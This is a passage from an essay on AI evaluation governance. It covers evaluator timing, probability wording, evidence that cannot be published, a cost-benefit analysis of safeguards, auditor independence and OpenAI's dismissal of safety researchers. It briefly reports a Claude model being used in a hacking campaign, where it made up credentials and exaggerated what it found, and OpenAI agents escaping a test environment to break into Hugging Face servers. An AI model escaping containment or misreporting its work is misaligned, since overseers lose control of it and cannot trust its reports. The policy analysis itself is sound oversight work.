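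Their verdict came out almost four months after the date it applied to, and Anthropic had released newer models by then. One way to handle this delay is to publish on a schedule. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluators assessed several companies at once and planned to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of when companies released models.

### Words for probabilities

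The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has the best-known system for stating confidence. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. The IPCC rates the amount, quality and agreement of the evidence on a separate scale, from very low to very high confidence. A panel on AI could usefully keep probability and confidence separate too, because it often has to report that a result looks clear but rests on a single study.

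The weakness of probability words is that readers don't interpret them as the writer intends. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the words were meant to convey. People's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, for both "very likely" and "very unlikely". Budescu's team found the same pattern in 24 countries in 2014. Readers did better when the numbers appeared next to the words in the sentence, which is an easy fix.

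Words like "unlikely" are also too coarse for rare disasters. If one expert puts a risk at 2% and another at 20%, both can truthfully call it "unlikely", and a joint report could use that word without either noticing that they differ tenfold. A verdict about a rare and serious harm therefore needs numbers, even if the panel is uncomfortable giving them.

### How disputes end, and who can complain

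*Scientific Controversies* (1987), edited by the philosophers H. Tristram Engelhardt and Arthur Caplan, is a collection on how disputes in science and technology end. Its contributors classify the endings slightly differently, but most disputes end by argument, authority, negotiation or abandonment.

A dispute ends by argument when one side shows that it is right by standards the other side accepts. The mathematicians who found the mistake in their curve-counting program had no grounds for complaint, but losers who never saw the evidence against them do.

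When someone with authority ends a dispute, the way they decided it determines whether the losers have a complaint. Judge Sheindlin ruled on the DNA evidence in the Castro case after 12 weeks of testimony from both sides, and he gave reasons that experts on both sides shared. The official who approved aspartame in 1981 overruled the three scientists appointed to consider whether it caused tumours. He had the legal power to do this and may have been right, but anyone who had relied on the scientists' hearing could reasonably ask why it was held.

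Negotiation is a good way to decide what to do, but not to establish what is true. The ceiling principle for DNA odds relied on a negotiated number, and both defence lawyers and geneticists had grounds to attack it. People left out of a negotiation can also object that nobody represented them.

People are most likely to abandon a dispute about an AI model, because the developer replaces the model and they move on. Nobody compared Claude Mythos Preview with an older model at equal spending, so the argument about whether it was a leap in finding software flaws stopped mattering. Whoever was right has the most reason to complain, because they get no credit and the other side can make the same mistake again. A panel that runs out of time should write "not settled" and say which test was missing.

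### Evidence that nobody can publish

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations and got into a few. It estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. It also admitted that Claude had sometimes made up login details or exaggerated what it had found.

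Security researchers complained that the report had no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses and file fingerprints an attacker leaves behind. Security companies routinely publish these so that other defenders can search their own networks. Without them, outsiders could not confirm the attack or the identity of the attackers. Some researchers suspected that the report was marketing. Anthropic had already corrected its announcement, which first said that the model made thousands of requests per second. The model had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

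The complaint was fair, but indicators would have settled less than the critics implied. They could have helped show that the attack happened and who was behind it, but only the logs of Claude's conversations could show that it did 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools, so there may have been few distinctive traces to publish. A company can also have decent reasons to keep logs private, because they may identify victims or help other criminals copy the method.

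One remedy is to let cleared reviewers read everything and publish their conclusions. Anthropic did this in 2026 on a different question, how much AI was speeding up its own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the reviewers' main conclusions in full, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. The reviewers had negotiated the right to disclose this, and they listed the kinds of evidence they could and could not discuss. This is much better than silence, but they also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot test the alternatives against it.

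An argument started almost at once over whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own policy, which is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, thought the company had already crossed it (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

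The estimate sits on the threshold and its range extends to both sides, so it is consistent with both readings. Anthropic and Cotra disagree mostly about how sure a company should be before it declares a threshold crossed, which the policy could have stated in advance. METR's comparison period may also differ from the policy's.

Another remedy is delayed release. Security researchers already give software makers time to repair a flaw before publishing it, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the same for outside assessors' findings. This works well when information needs to stay secret only for a while. Anthropic, for example, could have published its indicators once the victims had cleaned up their networks. Delay works poorly in biology, because a dangerous method stays dangerous. It also works only if the two sides fix the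 publication date beforehand. Otherwise the finding may come out after the model it describes has been retired.

The third option is to give the evidence to a body both sides trust, which can answer questions about it. For example, a national cybersecurity agency could have asked the victims whether Anthropic's account was accurate and published a yes or no. This reveals the least and requires the most trust, since the public has to trust the agency as well as the company.

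For the 2025 campaign, I would have combined the first two options by publishing the indicators after a delay and having a cleared reviewer read the logs and estimate the model's share of the work. The public could then have checked one claim directly and had an independent opinion on the other. Later attacks, such as the one Sophos described, make it more plausible that AI agents can do most of the work of a break-in, but they are not evidence about the 2025 campaign.

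Evaluators often keep more secret than they need to. UK AISI summarises a post by its Canadian counterpart arguing that evaluators should publish their aims and methods and hold back only sensitive details, such as test questions about weapons. Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments, because companies do not yet make claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. If she is right, the public can learn from private reviews what a few careful people think, but other researchers cannot use them to learn how to measure the risk better.

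### What to do at 2% and at 20%

People can agree on an action while they disagree about the facts. Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and two advisers disagree about the chance that criminals will use it for a major attack within a year. One says 2% and the other says 20%. They agree that the attack would cause $500 million in damage and that safeguards would have an 80% chance of preventing it.

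The safeguards are worth $400 million (0.8 × $500 million) times the probability, which is $8 million a year at 2% and $80 million at 20%. They are worth buying if they cost less than that, so the break-even probability is their annual cost divided by $400 million.

| Yearly cost of the safeguards | Break-even probability | Adviser at 2% | Adviser at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 0.75% | Buy | Buy |
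| $30 million | 7.5% | Don't buy | Buy |
| $100 million | 25% | Don't buy | Don't buy |

Their tenfold disagreement affects this decision only if the safeguards cost between $8 million and $80 million. If they cost $3 million or $100 million, paying for a panel to settle the probability would not help the company decide. It's worth doing this calculation before starting any of the procedures described so far.

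At $30 million a year, the advisers have a real conflict, but a temporary measure may resolve it. Three months of safeguards would cost $7.5 million. She thinks they would be worth $2 million, so the company would lose $5.5 million by adopting them. He thinks it would lose $12.5 million by skipping them. If a good test could be finished in those three months, she might well accept the $5.5 million loss rather than risk losing the argument and having the company pay for the whole year, which she thinks would waste $22 million.

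In real disputes, the two sides rarely agree on the other numbers. If the man who estimated 20% thought the safeguards would stop only a fifth of attacks, he would value them at $20 million and refuse to pay $30 million, even though he is the more worried of the two. The formula also breaks down if somebody enters an unlimited loss, because then any probability above zero justifies any cost. In that case, the two sides should argue openly about the size of the loss.

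### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic faced a decision like this when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stronger protections, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The company said it had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out as it had for every earlier model. It applied the protections anyway. They included filters that blocked a narrow range of weapons-related answers and more than a hundred security measures, some meant to prevent theft of the model.

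There was some evidence of danger. In one of Anthropic's tests, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Opus 4 as people with only the internet. The test was a written exercise, which is very different from laboratory work.

The main argument for the decision is that a company can loosen an unnecessary filter in a day but cannot get back a stolen model. The filters affected few users, and Anthropic learned how to run them before it had a model that clearly needed them. It also avoided delaying the release to wait for a long study.

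Critics can reply that some of those few users were biologists with legitimate questions, and that temporary measures tend to become permanent. Anthropic said it might relax the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold, but it set no date for deciding. Acting early also reduces the pressure to find out whether the model is above the threshold. A company that can always say "we could not rule it out" never has to publish a finding that others could prove wrong, and its announcement advertises the model's power as well.

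That summer's laboratory trial used Anthropic's models with the filters off and found no significant gain for novices. This doesn't show that the protections were a mistake, because the trial was too small to rule out a doubling and Anthropic had to decide in May with what it knew then. The decision looks sound to me, more clearly for the protections against theft than for the filters, because theft can't be reversed. But a precaution needs an expiry date as much as a verdict does. Anthropic could have promised to publish a determination within six months and to say what result would make it lift the filters.

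### Who can enforce a fair process

No one can yet force a developer to accept any of this. The closest thing to a requirement is an accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now promised to set up internal safety teams and bring in outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

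Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company that signs a contract on December 31 will have kept its promise before the auditor has examined anything.

Auditors' effectiveness depends on their independence, and people disagree about what independence requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. In October, Anthropic gave METR what it calls employee-like access. A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. He noted that METR discloses strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. He thinks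 an accountant in that position would have to withdraw. He adds that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can end its access at will.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold in its November review, which is some evidence against the worry about friendship. The access problem remains, and it seems to me more serious. An evaluator who can be shut out has a reason to be polite even if it has no friends at the company. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests that companies pay into a common fund, so that an evaluator doesn't depend on a single client for money. The evaluator would still need each company's permission for access.

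So the contracts matter a good deal, and some evaluators now publish theirs. OpenAI announced four "embedded assessors" in November: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its six-week pilot. Transluce takes no payment beyond computing costs and equipment. OpenAI vets its staff, decides which requests for access to grant, and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it will report which requests OpenAI refused, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

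*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a useful clause from Apollo's terms that bars OpenAI from redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that nobody can read the company's internal messages and that assessors may talk freely only to approved employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

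Access to employees was already contentious. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

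OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that the company did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

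The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting work and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. In a joint letter, the researchers deny leaking anything to the press and say Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

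Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not said which policies each researcher allegedly broke or shown evidence, and nobody else has confirmed the conversations the researchers describe. A company is entitled to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may be unable to explain itself without revealing more of them. This is another case where the evidence can't be published, so the same remedies apply. The board committee that will receive Transluce's unredacted report could read the investigation file, hear the three researchers, and publish a conclusion with its reasons.

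The dismissals can harm evaluations even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid it, so their safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. The new terms reduce that risk somewhat because they specify who may talk to whom, but they do so partly by limiting communication. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An evaluator's contract could protect employees too, by stating what they may share and letting someone outside the company's management decide whether they broke the rules.
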